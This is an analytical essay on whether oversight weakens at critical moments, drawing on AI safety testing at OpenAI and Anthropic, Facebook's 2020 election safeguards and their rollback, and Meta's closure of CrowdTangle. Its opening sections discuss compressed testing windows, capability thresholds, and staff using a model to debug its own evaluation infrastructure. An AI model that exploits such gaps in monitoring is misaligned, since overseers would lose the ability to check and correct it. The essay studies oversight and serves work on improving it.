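# Does oversight weaken at critical moments? Evidence from elections, AI releases and incidents

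## What oversight capacity is and how to tell whether it falls

Oversight means checking what an organisation or system does, and correcting or stopping it where necessary. Inspectors, auditors, regulators, safety testers and a company's own monitoring staff all do it. A common claim is that oversight weakens at critical moments, when an election, a product launch, a jump in a technology's abilities or an accident raises the stakes and the people doing the checking have less time, fewer colleagues or poorer access than before. In terms borrowed from economics, oversight is procyclical if it weakens as risk builds up and counter-cyclical if it strengthens.

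Artificial intelligence offers an example of oversight falling and one of it rising. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 with sometimes less than a week more recently. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a person who knew the testing work: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Sixteen months later, after a security incident, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks while it extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*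 (2026).

The first story comes from anonymous sources and the second from the company itself. Someone could collect stories of both kinds for years without learning which is more common. To find out, they would have to define what counts as a fall in oversight capacity.

### The parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity means the people, time, access, information and authority available to check what an organisation or system does. The people are testers, inspectors or analysts with the skills for the job. Time is how long they have before someone makes the decision their check is meant to inform. Access is what they can enter or use, such as a factory floor, a database, or an AI model with its safeguards switched off. Information is what they know about what they are checking, including how its makers built it and what went wrong in earlier tests. Authority is the power to demand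 answers, or to delay or stop the activity. Oversight can be weak even when most of these are strong. For example, a hundred inspectors with no right of entry can check very little of what happens inside a factory.

### How developers test an AI model

In AI, overseers often have to check a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A developer trains the model on vast amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. During training, staff save and test versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Release is when customers or the public can start using the model. The developer usually publishes a system card at that point, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards.

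Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the procedure. Staff tested several checkpoints, including "helpful-only" ones without the usual safeguards, and used the highest score that any checkpoint reached on dangerous abilities. Specialist teams wrote up the findings, and another internal team criticised them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decided which level of protection the model needed. They judged it against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one such threshold, called "Critical", for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

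External evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test its models. They include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government. The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before release. UK AISI's test of Opus 4.6 took three working days. External evaluators add people and expertise, but in Anthropic's procedure the company kept the authority.

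Oversight also matters before release. Developers use new models inside the company first, and a model that can attack computer systems is dangerous there too.

### Coverage, and four ways it can fall

A count of testers and days is hard to interpret without some idea of how much checking the job needed. Coverage is oversight capacity divided by the amount of checking that the situation requires:

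coverage = capacity ÷ need

Suppose an evaluator has 4 testers for 5 days, and a proper job would take 4 testers 20 days. Capacity is 4 × 5 = 20 tester-days. Need is 4 × 20 = 80 tester-days. Coverage is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

The same 25% can come about in quite different ways.

| What happens | Testing before release | Tester-days done | Tester-days needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in capacity | One tester for 20 days | 20 | 80 | 25% |
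| Late arrival | Four testers for 20 days, with only 5 of those days before release | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Compressed time | Four testers for 5 days, and then they stop | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Surge in need | Four testers for 20 days | 80 | 320 | 25% |

Late arrival and compressed time look alike on release day, but late testers eventually finish, and their findings can still lead to a repair or a recall. When the developer compresses the time, nobody does the other fifteen days of work.

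A surge in need is the hardest to spot, because the staff, budget and schedule all look the same as before. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes compulsory waiting periods, argues that more capable models have problems that short tests are worse at revealing, such as those that arise over long tasks or when many copies work together. Old tests also become less informative as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one standard set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Running them again on the next model would take just as much work and reveal less.

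Capacity and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose the evaluator that used to cover everything with 80 tester-days doubles its staff to eight for the same 20 days, while the need grows to 320 tester-days. Its capacity has doubled to 160 tester-days and its budget could be the largest it has ever had, but it now covers only half the work.

The division is a crude measure, though. Eighty testers with one day each cannot watch how a model behaves over a week-long task. Developers have also automated much of the work, so they can fit more testing into a day. Anthropic's automated audit put Opus 4.6 through about 2,400 simulated investigations, more than a team of four could do by hand in a week. A shorter testing window is therefore some evidence of lower capacity, but weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago.

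Someone also has to estimate how much oversight is needed. The science of testing AI models for safety is young, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about it and about the evaluators' independence. Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had attempted. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, argues that outside testers get only days, which is "not enough time". Both can be right, because Anthropic was describing capacity and the commentary was describing coverage. In most real cases we can hope to learn whether coverage rose or fell, but we should distrust any percentage given for the change.

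### Why coverage might fall when it matters

The most developed explanation is production pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, while staff find easier ways of working to avoid overload. People constantly try small variations in their work, and because both pressures push towards the accident boundary, the variations add up to a drift in that direction.

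People usually get no warning that they are close to an accident. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so when somebody skips one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people in charge of ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers and timetables had each been trying to work cheaply and efficiently in their own area, and none of them could see how their choices combined. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced this drift towards an accident in a computer simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how often it operates.

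There are some signs of weakened oversight in AI testing, where staff take shortcuts that are each sensible at the time. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it. The company thought the risk was small for this model but warned that teams on compressed schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

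But drift is slow and also happens in quiet years. Rasmussen's account implies a drop at critical moments only if the pressure peaks at those moments. That is plausible for a launch with a rival close behind, but much less obvious after an accident, when managers may suddenly find money for safety.

A second explanation concerns how overseers learn of trouble. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to watch over government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (summarised in Magazinnik 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to go to court, and waits for them to complain. Legislators who want re-election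 prefer fire alarms because other people spend the time and money on watching, and every complaint comes from someone who will be grateful for help.

McCubbins and Schwartz concluded from this that Congress does not neglect oversight and that the agencies are highly accountable. Their theory supports the claim that oversight weakens at critical moments only if outsiders cannot see the problem. Nobody outside a company can complain about a model that only its staff have used, and a complaint that arrives after an election cannot protect that election. Complaints may also surge during a crisis while the number of people answering them stays the same.

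Scholars have long argued about how far alarms suffice. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, wrote that some scholars expected expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power meant giving it up, while others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose objection Magazinnik also reports, adds that agencies move first and can choose procedures that suit them. A company that decides what outsiders get to see has much the same advantage.

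The third explanation is that oversight depends on the goodwill of the party under scrutiny. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, it told the US government "voluntarily", according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same article notes that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outpaced its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. In September, OpenAI offered to let outside groups test models during training, but named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). When OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that it had done so without being forced, but pointed out that the terms fell short of what its chief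 executive had pledged.

Voluntary cooperation is easiest when little depends on the result. A developer has the strongest reason to restrict access when a bad finding could delay its launch. But in one of these examples, a company volunteered for more scrutiny at a dangerous time. Oversight that depends on goodwill is therefore unreliable, but it can either weaken or strengthen at critical moments.

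The last explanation is political withdrawal, in which the people who hold the authority stop using it. MacDonald (2023) studied the opening statements of committee and subcommittee chairs at one congressional committee's hearings. A substantial share of the non-legislative hearings contained no oversight of government agencies, so counting hearings would overstate how much oversight the committee did. Its oversight began to decline in the mid to late 1980s, dropped abruptly in 1995, when Republicans took the majority, and has stayed low. But nothing about that timing suggests that the agencies had just become more dangerous. Withdrawal would weaken oversight at a critical moment only if politicians who dislike a form of oversight gained power as the need for it rose.

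### How to test the claim

MacDonald's study has a baseline, which many stories about failing oversight lack. Showing that oversight fell at a critical moment requires the same measurement from a quiet period. The press comparison of OpenAI's testing times has a baseline of one model, GPT-4, whose six months of testing may have been unusual even then. A long series of measurements also helps distinguish a reaction to a crisis from a longer trend. If oversight has been declining for thirty years, any crisis near the end of that period will coincide with weak oversight, whether or not the crisis contributed to it. Ideally, the comparison would also include a similar organisation that had no crisis.

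The choice of cases matters even more, because lapses at critical moments are the ones people notice. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and said studies had found this even in nuclear power plants. Most breaches have no visible effect. After an accident, investigators can easily find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did.

An invented example shows how much uneven investigation can mislead. Suppose an overseer skips a required check in one week out of ten, whatever the stakes. Over 1,000 weeks, of which 100 are critical and 900 are quiet, it skips 10 checks in critical weeks and 90 in quiet ones. Investigators review every critical week but only one quiet week in twenty, so they find all 10 critical lapses and 4 or 5 of the others. At least two thirds of the known lapses then come from critical weeks, although the overseer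 skipped checks at the same rate in both kinds of week.

To avoid this, researchers can choose a set of moments before looking at how oversight did, such as every national election in a period or every major model release by a given developer. They can then compare coverage in those moments with coverage in quiet ones. The claim holds for that kind of case if coverage is usually lower in the chosen moments, and fails if it is the same or higher.

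Cases where oversight rose are harder to find, because a check that works prevents the accident that would have led to an inquiry. In AI, the evidence can also be biased in the opposite direction, because developers like to publish the safeguards they add and have little reason to announce the ones they drop. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's pause, for example, comes from OpenAI. Even a real increase in capacity may not mean better coverage. OpenAI extended its monitoring because it believed its models had become more dangerous, and whether coverage rose depends on how much more dangerous they had become.

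## Facebook's emergency election measures, 2020 to 2021

Elections are the easiest critical moments to prepare for because their dates are known in advance. Rosen (2021) writes in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that Facebook began planning for the US presidential election of November 3, 2020 two years ahead and built up a worldwide safety and security staff of 35,000. On January 6, 2021, supporters of the defeated president, Donald Trump, stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. By then Facebook had switched off many of its election safeguards and broken up the team that designed them.

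The detailed dates make it less clear than it first appears that oversight lapsed exactly when it mattered. They are public largely because the Capitol riot led to an investigation. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the election team, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, and a House committee obtained more. The committee's staff summarised their findings in a 122-page draft, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023). The draft draws on many documents but never became an official finding, and Fresh Air noted that very little of the social media evidence reached the committee's final report.

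### Building up to the vote

Facebook's election work centred on Civic Integrity, a 300-person team that monitored misuse of the platform around elections, according to Fortune (2021). The team, headed by Samidh Chakrabarti, prepared 63 break-glass measures, which were temporary emergency limits on how content spreads.

Facebook's ordinary systems missed much of the content that broke its rules. Its software estimated how likely each post was to break a rule, and acted automatically only when that likelihood was very high. According to an employee's email in the staff draft, if Facebook required 95% of the posts it acted on to be real hate speech, it caught about 1% of the hate speech on the platform. To catch even 10%, it would have had to accept that more than three-quarters of the posts it acted on were not hate speech.

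Deleting posts on such weak evidence would have removed many harmless ones, but Facebook could show the posts to fewer people instead. One break-glass measure lowered each post in users' feeds in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be harmful, so a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech dropped by 10%. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, restricted this tool in April 2020 because he worried that it would reduce interaction between users. He later allowed it at full strength, but only in emergencies.

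In August 2020, staff warned that harmful political groups were growing faster than Facebook's systems could handle, and the software had difficulty classifying groups less than two or three weeks old. In October, Facebook stopped recommending political groups and any group less than 21 days old, and limited each person to 100 group invitations a day.

After the polls closed, violent incitement on the platform rose by as much as 45% by some measures, and false claims of voter fraud spread. Facebook launched a second batch of measures within days. One ranked news from publishers with high quality scores higher and news from those with low scores lower. Zuckerberg had held that change back in October because he was uneasy about altering which news people saw just before they voted.

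Up to this point, oversight had risen with risk, but so had the need for it. According to Facebook's internal report on the "Stop the Steal" movement, which BuzzFeed News published in full, there were far more misinformation cases than fact-checkers and reviewers could handle. Another internal document described review capacity as nearly exhausted. The share of cases reviewed may therefore have been falling while Facebook's capacity was at its peak.

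### Stop the Steal grew while the measures were on

The first Stop the Steal group appeared as votes were being counted and gained more than 361,000 members in under 23 hours. Facebook removed it because of calls for violence. Copies appeared immediately. By the end of November there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them.

Facebook had no policy against falsely claiming that an election had been stolen, so moderators could act against a group only after it had broken enough other rules. The internal report calls this enforcement "piecemeal". Staff examined groups one by one and missed the movement that connected them. Two-thirds of the people who joined the groups came through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of those invitations. Facebook's researchers concluded that the limits on invitations had worked "only to a certain extent".

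Chakrabarti wanted a working group to study the false claims. By his account, his manager Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, refused because even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action". A later rollback cannot explain this failure of information and authority, because it happened in November, while Facebook still had its election staff and most of its emergency tools.

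### What Facebook switched off

By early December, Facebook's measures of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels. The company set December 8 as its target date for ending the emergency measures. These are some of the dates in the staff draft:

| Measure | On | Off | Back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower posts in proportion to the suspicion of hate speech or incitement | October 20–29 | December 3 | January 6–25 |
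| Remove feed boosts for posts from groups unfit for recommendation | October 20 | December 7 | January 6 – April 5 |
| Freeze comments in groups with many hateful or violent ones | October | December 1 | January 6–29 |
| Lower posts that match keywords for voter-fraud claims | November 5 | November 30 | January 6–30, for other false claims |
| Lower posts from people who repeatedly share misinformation | November 5 | December 3 | January 14–29 |
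| Rank news by the quality of its publisher | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 – February 16 |
| Stop recommending political groups | October 20 | Stayed on | |
| Stop recommending groups under 21 days old | October 4 | Stayed on | |

Staff reduced several of the emergency measures in steps before ending them, and repeatedly extended some measures against incitement because of what they saw in the comments. They also mistakenly switched off three measures for groups too early, including the comment freeze and a block on groups renaming themselves to cast doubt on the election. When someone noticed, the company left the measures off because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

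The sources disagree about how much Facebook rolled back. The committee's staff counted at least 34 of the 63 measures as rolled back, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), citing an internal spreadsheet, reported as many as 22. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the invitation limits stayed in place, but the staff draft dates their removal to December 16. By either count, Facebook had dropped a substantial part of the measures before Christmas.

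On December 2, Rosen announced that Civic Integrity would be split across other teams. Haugen thought this weakened the work at a critical moment, while Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's expertise through the company. Documents show that managers had been planning the change for months, so it was probably not a reaction to the end of voting. But they could have waited until the new president took office. Many others who had worked on the election were exhausted and took leave or changed jobs, according to *Inside Facebook, Jan. 6 violence fueled anger, regret over missed warning signs*.

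Facebook defended itself publicly in October 2021, when news organisations published Haugen's documents. Rosen wrote that the company had planned through to the inauguration on January 20, kept its operations centre open and left many emergency measures on. He said it had turned others off gradually as warning signs receded. Much of this fits the documents. Fortune, which was critical of the company, also reported that the war room lasted until after the inauguration. Yet on January 5 Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, had to ask for a crisis centre for the following day. That suggests the operations centre was no longer running at the level it had during the election.

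### January 6

When the mob entered the Capitol, Facebook's staff began restoring emergency measures they had removed. A little less than two hours after the first breach, Haugen photographed a chart of possible responses. It listed some measures as "US2020 Levers, previously rolled back", according to O'Sullivan, Subramaniam and Duffy in *Not stopping 'Stop the Steal'*. Staff had already turned some back on and were still considering others. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* says users were reporting incitement at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate.

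Over the next few days, Facebook blocked group searches for "Stop the Steal", removed posts containing the phrase and stopped 8,500 risky users from creating groups or events. It was able to act this quickly in large part because it had prepared during the autumn.

The cycle began again in February, when Facebook's growth team urgently asked to end the remaining emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower invitation limits had cut accepted invitations by 16–29% and joins by 3–5%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. It also reported that the limit had slowed 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on a single day. An average across all groups can easily hide an effect on the few dangerous ones.

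### What the measures did to people's feeds

The best evidence on exposure comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with the usual feed, ranked by an algorithm. Their 2023 paper in *Science* reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023) that there was limited evidence that such differences changed people's political attitudes or behaviour.

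However, Facebook changed the algorithm halfway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the break-glass measures had altered the feed the experiment used as its normal condition. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Facebook's parent company, they measured views of news articles over about a year. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by around 24% in the period from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021. They argued that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

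As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of the newest-first feed was untrustworthy, which makes the algorithmic figure 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 5.9 ÷ 0.76, or about 7.8%, without them. The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41% to about 22%. But the two periods overlap for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and allowing for this gives an advantage of about 32%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so neither figure is a proper correction.

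Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a comparison between two feeds in late 2020, but the experiment doesn't show how Facebook's algorithm behaves in an ordinary month. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, *Science* published the criticism as a letter, along with an editorial saying the emergency efforts might have influenced the paper's conclusions.

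Bagchi and colleagues' estimate is also the closest thing to a measurement of what Facebook gave up in December, but the period it covers does not match the rollback well. The period of lower exposure includes the five weeks from December 10 to January 13, when the ranking by publisher quality was off. If that ranking caused most of the drop, exposure should have risen again in those weeks, but a four-month average cannot show whether it did. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the public does not know when most of the 63 measures were in place or what effects they had.

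A larger study, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), traced how posts spread around the election. Misinformation spread mainly from user to user, while most other widely shared content started from the pages of organisations and public figures, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*. This study also could not separate the effects of individual emergency measures. David Lazer told Northeastern University that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects", but that Facebook had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which one mattered.

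### Would keeping the measures have prevented the riot?

Nobody can show that keeping the measures on would have prevented the January 6 attack. Most of the movement's growth on Facebook came in November, while the measures were on. The committee's staff found that January 6 was not a major target for protesters until December 19, when Trump announced on Twitter a "big protest" in Washington. Much of the most explicit planning took place on fringe sites such as TheDonald.win, where users shared maps of the Capitol's tunnels. Television also spread the claims of fraud.

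It is more plausible that the rollback exposed more people to false claims and incitement in the last weeks before the riot. Facebook's own figures support this only loosely. According to one document, the penalty for repeat sharers of misinformation cut views of misinformation in political groups by roughly 42%, but misinformation's share of all group views stayed flat. Committee staff, who were unsympathetic to Facebook, concluded in their draft that the world "will never know" how conversations would have gone if the measures had stayed on.

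Committee investigators writing in Just Security also disagreed with Haugen about motive. She accused the company of putting growth before safety, and the February request from the growth team gives her some support. But the investigators found that proposals for bold action met political objections more often than financial ones. Facebook feared that Republicans would accuse it of censorship. This fear was probably strongest when the president was disputing the result, so it explains the weakness at that moment better than profit does.

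### The calendar and the risk

Facebook ended its measures mainly by the calendar, but it also considered the type of event, so its approach was less crude than its critics suggest. In early December, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked it to keep the measures until Georgia's Senate runoff on January 5. Facebook refused, saying they were for national events that might overwhelm its usual systems.

Facebook assessed risk before ending the measures, but it relied on poor indicators. Counts of violent posts had fallen, and on December 7 its security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum". But Trump still disputed the result, and Congress was due to count the electoral votes on January 6. Trump called supporters to Washington eleven days after the target date. Facebook did not restore any of the measures in the table until the riot had started.

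Coverage therefore probably did fall between mid-December and January 6, when Facebook had fewer tools and a scattered team to deal with a growing threat. Oversight had strengthened greatly for the scheduled event, the election, so the episode does not show that oversight on Facebook generally weakens when stakes are high. It was weak against a second danger, which grew out of the first and arrived after the election team had dispersed.

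Some other platforms took a different course. Twitter relaxed some policies after the election, but it estimated that its efforts to limit the spread of misleading tweets reduced their views by 40% in election week and about 80% by mid-December. YouTube made few special preparations. It banned claims of election fraud only on December 9, when Facebook was removing its emergency measures, and it left older videos up.

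### From 2020 to the 2026 midterms

Facebook continued its election work after breaking up its Civic Integrity team. For the 2022 midterms, Meta (2022) reported that it had hundreds of people across more than 40 teams permanently assigned to elections and that it was still using fact-checkers. This supports the claim that the company had moved the team's work elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether staff spread across many teams had as much influence as the original team.

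The larger change came in January 2025, nearly two years before the next national vote. Meta announced the end of independent fact-checking in the United States and cut back the automated detection of many kinds of rule-breaking. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content. Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), members of Congress complain that a post with a note can still spread freely, whereas posts that fact-checkers had flagged could lose reach.

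Meta kept the parts of its programme that are tied to election day. Meta (2026) promised to run an Election Operations Center and to block new political ads in the final week, because opponents might not have time to answer new claims. *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day* (Greenwood, 2026) reported in late October that the ad block was going ahead. The company also cited $30 billion of spending on safety and security over a decade. It had reported about $5 billion for 2021 alone, so the ten-year total doesn't show whether the 2026 budget had risen or fallen. Mullin and colleagues asked for the number of election staff in 2020, 2024 and 2026, which would help answer that question.

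In the month before the vote, Facebook, Instagram and Threads published 6,519 notes written by users. Of these, 1,669 concerned US politics, or about 54 a day across three of the world's largest platforms. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that many notes offered opinion or needless context. Coverage improved in one respect, because notes can correct politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. In 2024, Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts that had given outsiders a way to see what the notes missed.

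By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If so, a smaller staff could provide more oversight than before. But accuracy in ordinary times is a poor guide to accuracy in a fast-moving election, when mistakes may affect the accounts that matter most. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action to encourage early voting. The company first blamed unusual activity on the account, then gave a different explanation the next day.

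Brazil voted in the same month, and its electoral court had the power to demand more. After President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his accounts, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a daily fine of about $98,000. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. It then gave the court a list of 17 measures, Wallace reports. One was that a person would review any automated restriction of a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours.

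## The closing of researchers' access to platform data, 2023 to 2026

Journalists, academics and election officials monitored Facebook during the 2020 US election, many of them with a free tool called CrowdTangle. Meta, which owned the tool, closed it on August 14, 2024, 83 days before the next presidential election. Twitter had ended academics' free access to its data in 2023. Such outsiders cannot order a platform to act, but they can find problems that its staff have missed or would rather not publicise.

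### What CrowdTangle showed

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011 and offered it to digital publishers. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let researchers and media partners use it for free. According to *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (Kerr, 2024), no major social network had previously given the public a way to monitor trends in real time. Users could search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, see how many likes, comments and shares each had received, and make lists of pages to follow. Someone monitoring a local election could list the candidates' pages and see which of their posts were quickly gaining attention.

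CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) recounts that in 2020 Meta gave election boards in every US state access to CrowdTangle so that they could quickly spot misinformation and attempts to stop people voting. That year, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used CrowdTangle to run an automated Twitter account listing the US pages whose links got the strongest response on Facebook each day. Partisan news outlets and right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives.

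Academics also relied on the tool. A Google Scholar search for its name returned 2,740 papers, according to *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024).

However, CrowdTangle had a serious weakness because it counted reactions but not views. A post that millions of people saw and ignored looked less important than one that made a few thousand people angry. It also didn't show who saw a post. Roose's list showed what people reacted to most, which may have been quite different from what most people saw.

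### The closure and Meta's reasons for it

Meta announced on March 14, 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, asked Meta in a letter to delay the closure until January 2025, after the US election. More than 170 people and organisations signed the letter, including Silverman. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that dozens of groups, including Human Rights Watch, made the same request in May. Meta kept to its planned date, although by August Mozilla had counted over 50,000 signatures on letters and petitions, and members of Congress from both parties had warned that the timing was risky.

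In its notice to users, Meta said it wanted to concentrate its resources on the Meta Content Library, a replacement for CrowdTangle designed to meet new legal requirements for sharing data. It also called CrowdTangle "hard to maintain" and unrepresentative, according to Arab News' *Meta discontinues misinformation monitoring tool amid concerns over Hebrew moderation*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the tool captured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice" because it didn't measure reach.

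Clegg had a point about the data, since the Content Library shows how many people have viewed a post and includes comments and short videos, which CrowdTangle did not. Lena Frischlich, a researcher based in Denmark who tested an early version, told CJR that Meta had made substantial changes after hearing from testers.

But these are arguments for opening the new tool, not for closing the old one before November. Running both until January would have required money and staff time from Meta, but it would not have broken any European rule.

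### How the two tools compared

CJR's article reports a joint investigation by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Proof News and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute. They compared the tools on eleven topics and concluded that the Content Library had fewer features. These are the main differences in 2024:

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Anyone, until Meta stopped accepting new users | Academic and nonprofit researchers, which excluded most newsrooms |
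| Approval | No academic application | An application, which took some researchers a month or more |
| Finding posts | Direct links to public posts | No direct links, and no search by a post's web address |
| Following accounts | Custom lists, with each post's progress over time | Neither |
| Export | Automatic, several times a day if needed | Restricted, with no automatic export |
| Measures of popularity | Likes, comments and shares | Views as well |

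Researchers could apply for a simple web version or for an application programming interface (API), which let their own software request data. The API gave them more control but required approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and evidence of technical skill. CrowdTangle had not required any programming.

Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher who tested the library early, called it "more modern" but could not use it for one of his projects. His team used CrowdTangle to detect coordinated link sharing by groups of accounts, and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. The library did not allow that kind of export.

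Newsrooms lost the most. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* points out that the library's users could publish graphs and tables but no personal data. Even a reporter with access could not have named someone they found inciting violence.

The library offered more information to far fewer people, who generally needed more time to use it. That tradeoff can be good for a two-year study, but it is poor for checking a rumour about polling stations on the afternoon of an election.

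### How much of the platform researchers could see

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what Instagram shows users was available to researchers. From July 16 to November 6, 2024, they ran an automated account that looked mainly at political content on Instagram's Explore feed, which recommends posts from public accounts. They recorded everything Instagram sent to the account's browser and compared it with what Meta's Content Library offered researchers. They ran a similar test on TikTok around the German election of February 2025, and collected over 4,000 posts in all.

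The largest gap came from Meta's rule that an account needed a minimum number of followers. Meta lowered the minimum twice, and Bekavac and Mayer worked out how much of their 2024 feed each version would have covered:

| Minimum followers | When it applied | Posts from eligible accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 51% |
| 1,000 | From November 11, 2024 | 89% |
| 100 | From November 10, 2025 | 98% |

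So during the presidential campaign, about half the posts in this feed came from accounts below the limit. The first improvement came six days after the vote.

The 51% figure comes from one account's feed, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated it by applying the rule to follower counts rather than by counting failed searches. They treat smaller accounts as completely excluded, but they also describe 25,000 followers as the threshold for full access, so researchers may have been able to view some of these accounts' posts without downloading them. There is no comparable figure for CrowdTangle. Meta said the library covered a wider range of accounts than CrowdTangle had, and the audit doesn't contradict this.

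Other gaps have not closed. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 pieces of data, but the library's API supplied only 100. Judging by their names, the missing ones included fact-checking labels, content warnings and signs that Instagram was showing the post to fewer people. A researcher who found the post could not tell whether Meta had acted on it. This would make it hard for outsiders to notice if Meta switched measures like the break-glass measures of 2020 on or off.

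The library is also slow when speed matters most. Posts from newly created accounts can take up to four days to appear, so posts from an account created on the Saturday before a Tuesday election might not reach researchers until Wednesday. The growth of the first Stop the Steal group took less than a day. Live streams and Stories (Instagram posts that normally vanish after a day) never appear.

Deleted posts also disappear from the library, and both Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their own copies. On TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer found that 54% of the political posts in their feed were still online by March 4, 2025, compared with 79% of the other posts. Some of those removals were probably good moderation, but they still leave researchers with a record that contains less objectionable content than voters saw.

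Even the data Meta does provide is limited to 500,000 comments a week. The most commented post in the Instagram and TikTok feeds had about 3.2 million. Collecting the comments on a post that size would take more than six weeks under Meta's limit.

### Twitter and the effect on research projects

Twitter, now X, was a favourite of researchers because its API gave academics free access to its data. The company withdrew that free access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Academics now have to pay "hundreds of dollars a month", according to Duncan Allen of the election-monitoring group Democracy Reporting International, quoted in *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

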